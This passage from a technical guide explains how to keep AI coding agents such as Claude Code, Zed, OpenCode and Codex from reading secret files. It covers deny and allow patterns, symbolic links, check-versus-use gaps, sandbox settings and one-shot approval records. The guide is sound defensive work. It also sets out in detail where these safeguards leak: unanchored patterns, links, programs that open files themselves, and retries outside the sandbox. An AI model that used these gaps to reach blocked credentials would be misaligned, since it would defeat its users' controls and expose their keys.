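Claude Code also interprets a pattern like `src/**` differently depending on the type of rule. An allow rule covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder, while a deny or ask rule covers a folder named `src` at any depth. Both interpretations are cautious, because an allow rule for edits in `src/**` doesn't permit changes to a copy of someone else's library in `vendor/src`, and a deny rule for `secrets/**` also protects `services/login/secrets`. But the same deny rule blocks `docs/secrets/README.md`, which may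 only explain how the team stores its passwords. Writing the rule as `/secrets/**` in the project's settings restricts it to the top-level folder. The difference between rule types applies only to patterns with a single folder name before the `/**`. A pattern like `src/components/**` starts from the current folder in every type of rule.

Docker says its agent's patterns follow the Go language's `filepath.Match` function "with some extensions" and ignore case. In Go's function an asterisk stops at a slash, but according to Docker's documentation, `sudo*` matches `sudo rm -rf /`. A user who knows Go could easily misjudge how far a rule such as `write_file:path=/etc/*` reaches, so it is worth testing the rule on a file in a subfolder.

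In gitignore syntax, `[id]` matches a single letter, either `i` or `d`. Some web frameworks have developers name folders `[id]`, so a handwritten rule for `app/[id]/page.tsx` misses that folder. A backslash before the opening bracket fixes this. Claude Code adds the backslash when it saves a path that the user has approved, but not to rules that users write. If a path can't work as a gitignore pattern at all, Claude Code still applies a deny or ask rule to that exact path, but an allow rule approves nothing.

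Some projects have a `.claudeignore` file, presumably because someone expected it to work like `.gitignore`. Anthropic says that this file has no effect and that its entries belong in `Read` deny rules.

### Three patterns and sixteen files

Zed's documentation gives an example of how to protect sensitive files from edits. It contains three deny patterns:

```text
\.env
secrets?/
\.(pem|key)$
```

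The first pattern matches the characters `.env` anywhere in a path. The second matches `secret/` or `secrets/`, because the question mark makes the `s` optional. The third matches paths that end in `.pem` or `.key`, two common extensions for key files.

Zed doesn't apply patterns to reads, so this example is an illustration, not a test of Zed. Suppose a gate blocks reads of any file that matches one of the three patterns and allows all other reads. The project and the developer's home folder contain seven files with secrets and nine without.

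| File | Contents | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | The project's live keys | Correct block | `\.env` matches |
| `certs/server.pem` | The server's private key | Correct block | The path ends in `.pem` |
| `certs/server.pem.bak` | A backup of that key | Miss | The `$` allows nothing after `.pem` |
| `secrets.json` | Passwords for outside services | Miss | `secrets?/` needs a slash after the word |
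| `config/production.yml` | Settings, including the database password | Miss | No pattern covers it |
| `.aws/credentials` | Keys for Amazon's cloud services | Miss | No pattern covers it |
| `.ssh/id_ed25519` | A private key for logging in to other computers | Miss | No pattern covers it |
| `.env.example` | A template without real values | False block | `\.env` has no anchor at its end |
| `src/config.env.ts` | Source code | False block | `\.env` has no anchor at either end |
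| `docs/secrets/README.md` | Instructions for storing passwords | False block | `secrets?/` matches a folder anywhere in the path |
| `certs/ca-public.pem` | A public certificate | False block | Public and private files share the ending `.pem` |
| `slides/talk.key` | A presentation made with Apple's Keynote | False block | Keynote and key files share the ending `.key` |
| `src/main.rs`, `README.md`, `tests/login_test.py`, `package.json` | Ordinary code and documentation | Correct pass | No pattern matches |

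The gate blocks two of the seven secret files and five of the nine harmless ones, so most of the files it blocks are harmless.

Zed's full example does better because it requires the user's approval for any edit that no pattern covers, such as a change to `config/production.yml`. But many reads run without a prompt, as they do inside the project folder in Claude Code, and the agent can then read a file that the deny patterns miss.

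### Rewriting the patterns

Four new patterns correct most of these errors:

```text
(^|/)\.env(\.(local|production))?$
(^|/)secrets\.json$
\.pem(\.bak)?$
(^|/)\.(ssh|aws)/
```

The most useful part is `(^|/)`, which matches either the start of the path or a slash, so the match has to begin at a segment boundary. The first pattern no longer matches `src/config.env.ts`, because the character before `.env` is a `g`. It also requires the path to end right after `.env`, `.env.local` or `.env.production`, so it no longer blocks `.env.example`.

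Zed's documentation also offers `\b`, which matches the edge of a word, but it wouldn't help here. The pattern `\.env\b` still matches `.env.example` because the word `env` ends at the second dot.

The third pattern accepts an optional `.bak`. The fourth needs no `$` because it covers every file in the two credential folders, which are normally in the user's home folder. It starts with `(^|/)`, so it matches both `.ssh/id_ed25519` and the full path `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`. A pattern that starts with `^\.ssh/` would miss the full path. This is an easy mistake to make when copying a pattern into a Claude Code hook, because Claude Code gives its hooks absolute paths for these file tools.

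With the new patterns, the gate blocks six of the seven secret files and one of the nine harmless ones. That is seven files in total, the same number as before, but more of them are secret.

This score flatters the new patterns, since their author wrote them with the sixteen files in view. The optional `.bak` is there because the list contains a `.bak` file, and the `secrets?/` pattern is gone because the only `secrets` folder on the list holds documentation. Five more files give a different picture:

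| File | Contents | Zed's patterns | New patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env.staging` | Live keys for a test server | Correct block | Miss |
| `deploy/prod.env` | Live keys for the real server | Correct block | Miss |
| `certs/server.key` | A private key | Correct block | Miss |
| `secrets/payments.txt` | A password for the payment service | Correct block | Miss |
| `.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` | A public key, meant for sharing | Correct pass | False block |

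On these five files, the old patterns make no errors and the new ones get every file wrong. This shows that a score on files the author has already seen is weak evidence of how the patterns will do on the next project. It doesn't show that the old patterns are better, because these files were chosen as selectively as the first sixteen. A fair test needs enough files that the author didn't use when writing the rules. The later discussion of counting errors covers how many are enough.

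Two errors from the original list remain. The gate misses `config/production.yml` and blocks `certs/ca-public.pem`. A developer could quickly fix both by adding the first path to the patterns and making an exception for the second. Those fixes would be right for this project but wouldn't make good general rules. In another project, `production.yml` may contain only the log level and the address of a public website. PEM is a text format that can hold a public certificate, a private key or both, and you can't tell which from a name like `server.pem`.

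A project's folder layout can help distinguish files that their extensions don't. If a team keeps its certificates in `certs/public` and its keys in `certs/private`, a short rule for `certs/private` accurately blocks the keys, as long as everyone puts files in the right folder. Otherwise, the gate needs a different kind of check that looks at each file's contents.

### Patterns that match too much or too little

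Software had these problems long before AI agents. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of mistakes that make software insecure. *CWE-625* describes permissive regular expressions, which match more than their author intended, often because they lack anchors marking the beginning and end of the text or use a wildcard where only certain characters are acceptable. *CWE-777* deals specifically with missing anchors. *CWE-186* describes the opposite of a permissive expression, a pattern that doesn't match everything it should.

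A pattern that matches too much blocks harmless files when it is in a deny rule, as `\.env` does with the template, but lets secret files through when it is in an allow rule. MITRE's warning about missing anchors concerns allow lists for this reason. Without anchors, the check accepts input with unwanted text before or after the part that matches.

Zed's example contains a loose allow pattern of this kind, which permits edits to any path ending in `.md`, `.txt` or `.json` so that the user isn't prompted about documentation and data files. No deny pattern in the example covers `secrets.json`, so Zed would let the agent edit that file without asking. The allow pattern is anchored, but it matches files by format, which has no bearing on whether they are secret. Adding a deny pattern for `secrets.json` would stop the agent from editing it.

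Patterns that match too little have the opposite effects. An allow rule that leaves out a harmless file causes an unnecessary prompt or refusal, and a deny rule that leaves out a secret file causes a miss. MITRE's entry mentions a filter that checked for files ending in `.php` but overlooked those ending in `.php.ns`, which the Apache web server still ran as PHP programs. Similarly, the extra ending in `server.pem.bak` keeps the pattern from matching, but the backup key in the file still works.

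Recent vulnerabilities in web software show both mistakes in access rules:

- GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists an error in tinyauth, a login service for web applications. Before version 5.1.3, a missing anchor let requests bypass its rules.
- Jupyter Server, which runs interactive programming notebooks, checks which websites may contact it. CIRCL's *Regular Expression without Anchors*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, explains that versions up to 2.17.0 used a Python function, `re.match`, that anchors a pattern only at the start.
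- Envoy is a program that sits in front of web services and filters requests. According to GCVE's *Overly Restrictive Regular Expression*, its path matcher wrongly treated `*` as a character that can't occur in a path. Paths that contained one didn't match, and some access rules could fail as a result. Envoy's developers fixed this in 2025.

A Python hook that applies `\.env` to an absolute path with `re.match` never blocks anything, because `re.match` checks only the start of the path, which is a slash. `re.search` checks the whole path, and anchors can then be added as the rule needs them. A pattern that lists the characters allowed in a file name, as Envoy's did, will eventually miss a file name that contains a different one. For example, `certs/\w+\.pem$` misses `certs/my-server.pem` because `\w` doesn't match hyphens. Replacing `\w+` with `[^/]+` allows any character except a slash.

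MITRE recommends splitting a large expression into several smaller ones if that makes it simpler, and testing it at its boundaries. For a path pattern, testing the boundaries means trying names that differ from the intended one in one way. For `.env`, these would include `.env` in a subfolder, `.ENV`, a name with something added before or after `.env`, and a folder called `.env`. The author should decide the correct result for each name before running the test. Some names need more thought, such as `.envrc`, because some developers also keep keys in it. Zed's `\.env` blocks that file, while the rewritten pattern and OpenCode's defaults don't.

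A developer can also run the patterns over a real project. The following commands do this for the four new patterns:

```bash
rules='(^|/)\.env(\.(local|production))?$|(^|/)secrets\.json$'
rules="$rules"'|\.pem(\.bak)?$|(^|/)\.(ssh|aws)/'

git ls-files | grep -Ei "$rules"
git ls-files --others --directory | grep -Eiv "$rules"
```

The first search prints the files under version control that the patterns would block. Teams normally keep secrets out of version control, so most of these are false blocks, and the rest are secrets someone committed by mistake. The second search prints the files and folders outside version control that the patterns would let through. Local secrets are usually kept outside version control, so the developer can check this list for secrets the patterns miss. A folder entirely outside version control appears as a single line, so the developer has to look inside it.

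### Listing forbidden paths or permitted ones

All the patterns so far list what the agent must not read. MITRE's *CWE-184* explains that such lists fail because developers tend to include the best-known dangerous inputs and attackers look for the others. It recommends combining a deny list with a list of known good inputs instead of relying on the deny list alone. The entry is about hostile input in general, but three of the five misses in the sixteen-file example also happened because nobody had thought of `.aws`, `.ssh` or `config/production.yml`.

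A list of permitted paths for the same files could consist of two patterns:

```text
^(src|tests|docs)/
^(README\.md|package\.json)$
```

Here the paths are relative to the project folder, and the gate blocks everything that matches neither pattern. It blocks all seven secret files without naming any of them, but also three of the nine harmless files (`.env.example`, `certs/ca-public.pem` and `slides/talk.key`). The author of these patterns could also see the list of files, so the exact numbers mean little, but the kind of error is typical. A deny list tends to miss secret files because it lets the agent read any new file the list didn't anticipate, while an allow list blocks such files and so tends to produce false blocks.

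False blocks are easier to notice than misses, which may leave no visible trace. After a false block, the agent stops or the user sees a prompt, and someone can extend the allow list. But a growing project needs frequent extensions. If a developer adds a folder called `migrations`, the agent can't read it until somebody changes the rules. A user who tires of this may permit the whole project.

An allow list can have misses too. MITRE has a separate entry for lists that permit something unsafe because their author assumed it was safe. Including `tests` in the list above makes that assumption. Developers sometimes paste a real key into a test to get it working, and the agent can then read the key because the file is permitted.

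OpenCode can combine both kinds of list, since the last matching rule applies:

```json
"permissions": [
  { "action": "read", "resource": "*", "effect": "ask" },
  { "action": "read", "resource": "src/*", "effect": "allow" },
  { "action": "read", "resource": "tests/*", "effect": "allow" },
  { "action": "read", "resource": "docs/*", "effect": "allow" },
  { "action": "read", "resource": "*.env", "effect": "deny" },
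  { "action": "read", "resource": "*.pem", "effect": "deny" }
]
```

OpenCode asks for approval for any file outside the three folders, so a file left out of the rules by mistake triggers a prompt instead of a refusal. The two deny rules come last because OpenCode's asterisk also matches slashes. Without them, `src/*` would also allow `src/.env`. For an unattended run with `--auto`, the first rule should be `deny`.

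In Claude Code, a detailed allow list works better in a hook than in permission rules, because a deny or ask rule broad enough to cover all other reads would also override the allow rules.

The simplest allow list permits only the project folder. It is easy to maintain and would block both `.aws/credentials` and `.ssh/id_ed25519`, which are normally outside the project. OpenCode lets agents read outside the project without a prompt by default, but a single ask rule for the `external_directory` action makes it prompt first. Claude Code has the setting `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` for the same purpose. Within the project, a deny list is often more practical while a developer is present and the code keeps changing. For an unattended agent with a narrow job, such as updating the documentation, listing the few folders it needs is easier than listing every file that could hold a key.

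## Checking the real file and covering other routes to it

Deny lists and allow lists both compare a pattern with the text of a path. But a path is only a name for a file, and one file can have several names. Even a well-written pattern fails if it covers one name and the agent uses another. Patterns also do nothing about a program that opens the file without going through the gate. A gate can handle most alternative names by working out which file a path leads to. For programs that open files themselves, it has to rely on the operating system.

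### Why one file has several names

Zed's *Sandboxing* loosely describes a path as a location where a file might exist. Linux identifies the file itself by a separate record called an inode. A path can lead to different inodes at different times, and several paths can lead to the same inode.

| Reason for the second name | One name | Another name for the same file |
|---|---|---|
| Relative parts | `.env` | `tests/../.env` |
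| Symbolic link | `.env` | `settings.txt`, a link to `.env` |
| Letter case, on most Macs and Windows computers | `.env` | `.ENV` |
| System alias on macOS | `/etc/hosts` | `/private/etc/hosts` |
| Windows drive opened from Linux | `C:\foo\bar.txt` | `/mnt/c/foo/bar.txt` |

Two dots in a path mean the folder above. A symbolic link is a small file that holds another path, and a program that opens the link gets the file at that path. Developers often use links for harmless reasons, such as sharing one folder among several projects.

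The canonical path is the single absolute path that remains after a program resolves links, relative parts and alternative spellings. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the mistake of checking a path before resolving it. In its example, a Java program accepts only paths that start with `/safe_dir/`. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes this check, but its canonical form is `/`, the top of the file system. The corrected program resolves the path first and then compares the result. Without the slash after `safe_dir`, the program would also accept a folder called `/safe_dir_old`.

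`guard-env.sh` makes a similar mistake. It doesn't follow links, so it would let the agent read `settings.txt` in the table above. On macOS and Linux, these lines can replace everything between the script's check for a missing path and its log entry:

```bash
real=$(python3 -c 'import os, sys; print(os.path.realpath(sys.argv[1]))' "$path") ||
  refuse "guard-env could not resolve this path and refused it."

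shopt -s nocasematch   # treat .ENV like .env
verdict=pass
for name in "${path##*/}" "${real##*/}"; do
  case "$name" in
    .env.example)  ;;
    .env|.env.*)   verdict=deny; break ;;
  esac
done
```

The script now checks both the requested name and the resolved one, and refuses the call if either is protected. It therefore refuses a link named `.env.example` that leads to `.env`, even though it allows the template with that name. If Python is missing, the script refuses every call.

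Resolving a path doesn't help with hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and neither name points to the other. MITRE's *CWE-59*, on programs that follow links to unintended files, lists a program that checked for symbolic links but could still be attacked through a hard link. Asking the user about every file with more than one name would cause many needless prompts, because some package managers, such as pnpm, fill projects with hard links to save disk space. MITRE recommends giving each part of a system only the access it needs. For an agent, that could mean a separate user account with no right to read the key. On Linux and macOS, access rights belong to the file rather than its name, so they apply to hard links too.

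### The gap between check and use

Even a correctly resolved path can lead to a different file by the time the harness opens it. MITRE's *CWE-367* covers this gap between check and use. In one of its examples, a program checks whether the user may write to a file and then opens it. Both steps use the file's name, so the program may open a different file from the one it checked. In another, the program resolves a link before checking who owns the file, but someone could still replace the file with a new link before the program reads it.

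In most programs this gap lasts a fraction of a second. With an ask rule, it can last until a person answers the prompt, and a build or another agent may be changing files in the same folder during that time. MITRE notes that shortening the gap makes an attack harder but doesn't fix the problem.

A safer order has four steps:

1. Resolve the requested path to its canonical path. If that fails, for example because links form a loop, refuse the call.
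2. Compare both paths with the rules, and ask the user if a rule requires it.
3. Open the file, but don't pass any of its text to the model yet.
4. Confirm that the opened file is the one the gate checked. Then read from the open file instead of looking up its name again.

When a program opens a file on Linux, it gets a file descriptor, which keeps referring to that file even if someone later changes what the path points to. Zed says that holding a descriptor lets its sandbox "pin" the correct inode. It can't guarantee this for files on a Windows drive opened from Linux, although it found no way to exploit the weakness in its own tests. Keeping the project in the Linux file system avoids the problem.

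Anthropic says that when a Claude Code tool opens an approved file, it similarly confirms that the path still resolves to the location that the permission check approved. If Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, its tools for reading, editing and writing files refuse the operation.

A hook can carry out only the first two steps because it finishes before the harness opens the file, which is another reason to keep a deny rule underneath it. The confirmation checks only the file's location. If a build script writes a live key into an approved log file before the harness reads it, all four steps succeed and the key reaches the model.

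### How Claude Code treats links

When a path goes through a symbolic link, Claude Code compares its rules with both the requested path and the resolved one. An allow rule applies only if both paths match it, while a deny rule applies if either does. A link can therefore restrict access to a file, but it can't extend an allow rule to a file outside the rule's folder.

Anthropic illustrates this with a user who allows `Read(./project/**)` and denies `Read(~/.ssh/**)`. The `project` folder contains a link called `key`, which leads to `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key for logging in to other computers over SSH. The agent asks to read `./project/key`:

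| Rule | Requested path: `./project/key` | Resolved path: `~/.ssh/id_rsa` | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow `Read(./project/**)` | Match | No match | No, because both must match |
| Deny `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | No match | Match | Yes, because one match is enough |

Claude Code blocks the read. If the user had forgotten the deny rule, the allow rule still wouldn't approve it.

A gate that compared only the resolved path would also block this read, but it would fail if, for example, the project's `secrets` folder were a link to `/srv/vault/2026`. The resolved path wouldn't contain `secrets`, so a deny rule for `secrets/**` could match only the requested path.

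The agent might also ask for a file in `/srv/vault/2026` without using the link. Claude Code handles this on macOS and Linux by resolving links in some of the rules too. A deny or ask rule that starts with `/`, `~/` or `//` and goes through a linked folder also applies at the folder's real location. On a Mac, for example, denying `Read(//etc/**)` also blocks `/private/etc/hosts`. Versions before 2.1.268 didn't do this. To protect the vault folder, a rule in the project's settings should therefore include the leading slash, as in `/secrets/**`.

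### When a link causes a false block

Links to shared folders can cause false blocks. Suppose a team keeps its documentation in `/srv/team/docs`, and each project has a link to it named `docs`. When the agent asks for `docs/login.md`, the path resolves to a file outside the project. An allow rule for the project's `docs` folder doesn't apply, because the requested path matches the rule but the resolved path doesn't. The user may then have to approve access to harmless documentation, and an unattended run may stop.

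Allowing only `Read(//srv/team/docs/**)` is not enough when the agent reads through the link, because only the resolved path matches. The rule works if the agent uses the real path, and the user can add an instruction to do so to the project's standing notes. The user could also add `/srv/team/docs` as a working directory, which makes its files readable without a prompt. This is more convenient but grants more access, because sandboxed commands can write to added directories by default.

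In Claude Code, an allow rule can't override a deny rule. If a company denies all of `/srv` to keep agents away from shared drives, Claude Code also blocks any documentation stored there. To restore access, an administrator has to narrow the rule, or the team has to copy the documentation into the project.

If the path Claude wants to edit is itself a link, the editing tools reject the edit and direct Claude to the link's target. Claude can then ask to edit the target by its real path, which makes it clearer to the user which file will change.

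### What a file rule covers

Resolving paths helps only when the harness detects that a call will access a file. In Claude Code, a `Read` deny rule covers the built-in tools that read files, although Anthropic describes its coverage of tools such as Grep and Glob as best-effort. The rule also covers files mentioned with `@`, text that a connected code editor shares with Claude, and some shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing a named file.

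The same rule stops the Edit and Write tools from changing the file, but blocking the notebook editor requires an `Edit` deny rule. A path rule for searches has to be a `Read` rule, because one written for Grep or Glob has no effect. Secrets need a deny rule rather than an ask rule, because a search of a larger folder can return a matching file without triggering the ask rule's prompt.

A `Read` deny rule on its own doesn't cover programs that open files themselves. In the login example, the agent runs the project's tests, and the test program loads `.env` when it starts. The agent has done nothing improper, and the tool call names only the test program. But if a failing test prints its settings, the key ends up in the model's context.

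Checking the command more closely can't fix this, because the files a program opens depend on its code, which the agent may have just changed. A longer list of recognised commands would reduce the gap without closing it. To stop the test program from reading `.env`, the operating system has to refuse to open the file.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a process and its child processes can read, write or contact. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* compares Claude Code's sandbox with its permission rules. The table combines that comparison with details from Anthropic.

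| | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What they govern | The built-in file tools, and every other tool before it runs | Shell commands and all the processes they start |
| What enforces them | Claude Code, before the call | The operating system, while the command runs |
| What they don't cover | Files that a running program opens itself | The built-in file tools, hooks, and local add-on programs that give the agent more tools |
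| Whether users can widen access | Not if an administrator has set a deny rule | Yes, unless an administrator locks the relevant settings |

According to the university, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. The sandbox's `denyRead` setting stops shell commands from reading a file but has no effect on the Read tool.

The sandbox is off by default, and turning it on doesn't protect secrets by itself either. When it is on, commands can write only to a few places, mainly the working directory and a temporary folder, but they can still read almost the whole computer. Anthropic says there is no built-in list of credential files to block.

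A `Read` deny rule can cover both routes, because Claude Code adds the rule's path to the sandbox's limits. A user could put these settings in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The last two settings change defaults that let commands run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it, much as it continues after a hook fails. With `failIfUnavailable`, it exits instead. By default, Claude can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns these retries off.

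Codex instead makes deny rules for files part of its sandbox, and OpenAI says Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen policy. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for files that match a pattern such as `**/*.env` before the sandbox starts. A setting limits the depth of that search, so a project with deeply nested folders needs a higher limit or exact paths.

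Zed limits writes and network access for terminal commands but lets them read most of the computer. Its path patterns don't cover reads either, so a user who wants to keep a key from the agent needs another safeguard, such as a container without the key.

### Who can widen the limits

Administrators can require the sandbox on every developer's computer. The University of Vermont sets default restrictions for Claude Code on the computers it manages. But Claude Code combines some lists from all settings files, including `allowRead`, which reopens paths inside a blocked area, so a developer can use it to reopen a path that the administrator meant to keep closed. The managed setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` prevents this by accepting only the administrator's entries.

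When `allowRead` and `denyRead` overlap, the university's guide, updated in August 2026, says that `allowRead` takes precedence, while Anthropic now says that the rule with the narrower path applies. Both rules give the same result for an example in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which blocks the home folder and reopens the project inside it. If the user then blocks `.env` within the project, the file stays blocked under Anthropic's rule but becomes readable under the university's. A user can check the installed version with a dummy file before relying on either rule.

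Credential files can be protected more firmly with a deny entry under `sandbox.credentials`, which any settings file can add and no other settings file can remove. These entries apply only to sandboxed commands, so blocking the file tools still requires a `Read` deny rule.

### What the sandbox costs

Anthropic rates the effort to set up the sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. Macs have the necessary software built in. Linux users install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to their security settings. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows, so users there must run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows.

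Broken tools are probably the larger drawback. Docker, which many projects use to run databases and other services, doesn't work in the sandbox. Blocking `~/.ssh` can stop Git from connecting over SSH. Git can also fail when a merge has to replace a file that the sandbox protects. Users can exempt individual commands, but an exempted command runs with the user's full access, so exemptions should be as narrow as possible.

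Blocking `.env` can also break the tests the agent is trying to fix, because the sandbox applies the same limit to every command. The simplest remedy is to give the tests a separate file with keys to a test account. Anthropic also offers masking on Linux, where commands read a copy of the file with a placeholder instead of the key, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real key into requests to approved servers. On a Mac, masking blocks the file. If a user specifies which part of the file to mask and Claude Code can't find that part, commands on Linux can read the real file by default. Anthropic therefore recommends blocking a file when the user isn't sure the masking pattern will find the secret.

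A sandbox also doesn't control what happens to a file after the command ends. An agent working inside the sandbox may change a build script that the developer later runs outside it. Zed recommends reviewing changes before committing them, and it makes sense to review changed scripts before running them too. The user can run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine to put hooks, file tools and add-on programs behind the same boundary as shell commands.

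### Choosing a control for each path

The table lists suggested controls for a Claude Code user who has turned on the sandbox. A `Read` deny rule counts as both because Claude Code also passes its path to the sandbox.

| Path | Control | How to set it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/.ssh/` | Both | Deny `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | Git may need to connect over HTTPS instead of SSH |
| `~/.aws/` | Both | Deny `Read(~/.aws/**)` | Amazon's command-line tools can't use the keys stored there |
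| `.env` with live keys | Both | Deny `Read(.env)` | Tests need a separate file with test keys |
| `.env` that the tests must load | Rule only | Use `guard-env.sh` without a `Read` deny rule | Commands can still read the file, so it should hold only test keys |
| `certs/private/` | Both | Deny `Read(certs/private/**)` | A local server that needs the key must run outside the sandbox |
| `.claude/` settings and hooks | Both | Deny `Edit(.claude/**)`; the sandbox already blocks commands from changing these files | The developer changes hooks by hand |
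| `~/.zshrc` and other startup files in the home folder | Sandbox only | No entry needed, because commands can't write there by default | The editing tools still follow the current permission mode |
| Other personal files outside the project | Both | Turn on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Shared folders must be added as working directories |

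## Approving one call without approving the next

A permanent rule suits a file for which the answer is always the same. The agent hardly ever needs `~/.ssh/`, so the developer can deny access permanently. Access to `config/production.yml` is harder to decide in advance. In the example project, this file holds the live site's settings, including the database password. Suppose the login test now passes on the developer's computer, but customers still can't sign in to the live site. The agent asks to read the file to find the address the site uses for the sign-in service. The developer may well agree to this read without wanting the agent to open the file again next week. They can limit their approval this way only if the harness offers that option.

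### How far a yes reaches

An approval can cover one call, the rest of the session, every later call that fits a saved pattern, or everything a tool can do.

| Scope | Claude Code | OpenCode | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | "Yes" | "Allow once" | "Allow once" |
| Rest of the session | Offered for changes to files | Not among the choices | Not among the choices |
| Saved pattern | "Yes, and don't ask again", for the repository | "Allow always", for the project | "Always for" a pattern |
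| Whole tool | Only through a rule the user writes, such as `Bash` | "Allow always", if the tool proposes the pattern `*` | "Always for" the tool |

When the agent tries to run `npm test`, Claude Code offers to stop asking about `npm test *`. If the user accepts, Claude Code writes an allow rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` at the top of the repository. The rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository, including its worktrees (extra working copies of the same project).

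Some prompts in Claude Code offer only a one-time approval. Anthropic explains that broader options appear only when the prompt can show the user everything they would allow. For example, `watch` repeatedly runs whatever command follows it, so a rule for `watch *` would permit any command. Claude Code therefore doesn't let such a rule approve anything.

This is a good principle for any gate, though a user can see the whole rule without knowing what effects it will have. The user can read all of `npm test *` in the prompt, but the tests run code that the agent may change after the user approves the rule.

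If the user approves a chain of commands with "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. For a part that moves into a folder outside the working directories, it saves a `Read` rule for that folder, so approving a command can also grant access to files. The `/permissions` dialog lists every saved rule with the file it comes from, and the user can remove rules there while the agent is working.

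In OpenCode, choosing "Allow always" saves a pattern that the tool proposes. According to OpenCode, approving `git status --short` may save `git status *`, while some tools propose `*`. A saved approval never overrides a deny rule in the configuration, but it does override the ask rule that caused the prompt. A user who wants to decide about `config/production.yml` each time therefore has to choose "Allow once" each time.

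Zed offers to save a pattern only when it can extract a safe one. For MCP tools, which outside programs supply through a common protocol, it offers no pattern, so the only standing approval covers the whole tool. If the tool is GitHub's `create_issue`, that approval covers every future issue, whatever text the agent puts in it. "Allow once" is the better answer if any of those issues might be public. Users can also make a refusal permanent from Zed's menu, so clicking too quickly can cause a false block that lasts until someone edits the settings.

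Claude Code users can require a prompt each time the agent reads a particular file by writing an ask rule, such as `Read(config/production.yml)`. A saved allow rule doesn't override it, and it prompts the user even in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most other actions. The rule doesn't reliably cover searches of a folder that contains the file.

Users can attach a comment to a one-time answer, but not to the broader options. Anthropic says that Claude Code runs an approved action first and sends the comment afterwards. If a file contains both an address and a password, and a developer answers "Yes, but only look at the address", the agent reads the password before it gets the comment. If the developer instead answers No and puts the address in the comment, the agent gets the address without reading the file.

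### Building a one-shot approval

"Allow once" sounds precise, but the harness still has to decide what counts as the same call. The file may change while the prompt is open. Two calls may start at the same moment, or a call may fail and the agent may try it again. A strict one-shot approval handles these cases by recording exactly what the person approved:

```json
{
  "approval": "a-0412",
  "session": "7f3c",
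  "tool": "Read",
  "arguments": { "file_path": "/home/ana/shop/config/production.yml" },
  "resolved_path": "/home/ana/shop/config/production.yml",
  "file_hash": "9b1c52e0",
  "expires_at": "2026-11-12T14:07:00Z",
  "used_at": null
}
```

The `file_hash` (shortened here) is a fingerprint that the harness computes from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. This makes it possible to detect a script that writes a new key into the file after the person has approved the file, which a path check would miss.

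1. **Hold the call.** The harness gives the call an approval number, resolves the path and computes the fingerprint. It passes none of the file's text to the model.
2. **Show the recorded values.** The prompt displays the tool, the arguments and the resolved path in full. The model may add a reason, but the approval covers only the recorded values. If they don't fit in the prompt, the person needs a way to see the rest before answering.
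3. **Save the answer with an expiry time.** Two minutes is enough if the call starts as soon as the person agrees. Someone who approves requests from a phone or a ticket system may need longer.
4. **Check the file again.** The harness resolves the path once more, opens the file, reads it into its own memory and recomputes the fingerprint.
5. **Use up the approval and release the text.** A single database operation compares every field and marks the approval as used. The model receives the text only if that operation succeeds.

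The last step could look like this in SQL, the usual language for databases:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET used_at = :now
WHERE approval = :approval
  AND session = :session
  AND tool = :tool
  AND arguments = :arguments
  AND resolved_path = :resolved_path
  AND file_hash = :file_hash
  AND used_at IS NULL
  AND expires_at > :now;
```

The harness marks the approval as used with a single database command that matches only an unused approval, and it continues only if that command changes exactly one row. If it looked up the approval and marked it as used in separate commands, two simultaneous calls could both find it unused. With a single command, one call changes the row and proceeds, while the other finds no matching row and is blocked. For a shell command, the harness would do this immediately before starting the process.

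If the harness crashes after marking the approval as used but before delivering the text, the developer has to answer again. Delivering the text first would avoid that prompt, but a crash before the approval was marked would leave a used approval looking unused.

In the example, the agent asks at 14:02 and the developer agrees at 14:05:

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The harness carries out the read at once | The model receives the file | Every field matches |
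| The agent asks for the same file at 14:20 | New prompt | The first read used up the approval |
| The read fails because of a disk fault, and the agent tries again | New prompt | The retry is a new call |
| A colleague changes the database password before 14:05 | New prompt | The fingerprint differs |
| A script replaces the file with a link to another one | New prompt | The resolved path differs |
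| An agent in another session asks for the file | New prompt | The session differs |
| The laptop goes to sleep just after the answer and wakes an hour later | New prompt | The approval has expired |

A retry should need a new approval because the harness often can't determine how far a failed call got. A push to a server may have succeeded even though the reply never arrived, so a second attempt could repeat the action. The rule also covers failed reads, where a new prompt can seem pedantic, because one rule for all retries is easier to check than a list of harmless failures.

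The prompt at 14:20 is harder to justify. If the file hasn't changed and its text is still in the model's context, reading it again reveals nothing new. A harness could reasonably let approval to read one file last until the end of the session, as long as the file doesn't change. Reusing an approval would be unwise for calls that have a new effect each time, such as sending a message.

An agent that reads a password under a one-time approval still has the password after the approval expires, so later calls that could send it elsewhere need their own controls.

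The approval record may also contain secrets. A path is usually harmless, but a shell command's arguments can include a password. The harness should therefore keep approval records outside the project folder and delete them when they are no longer needed.

### When confirmations run out

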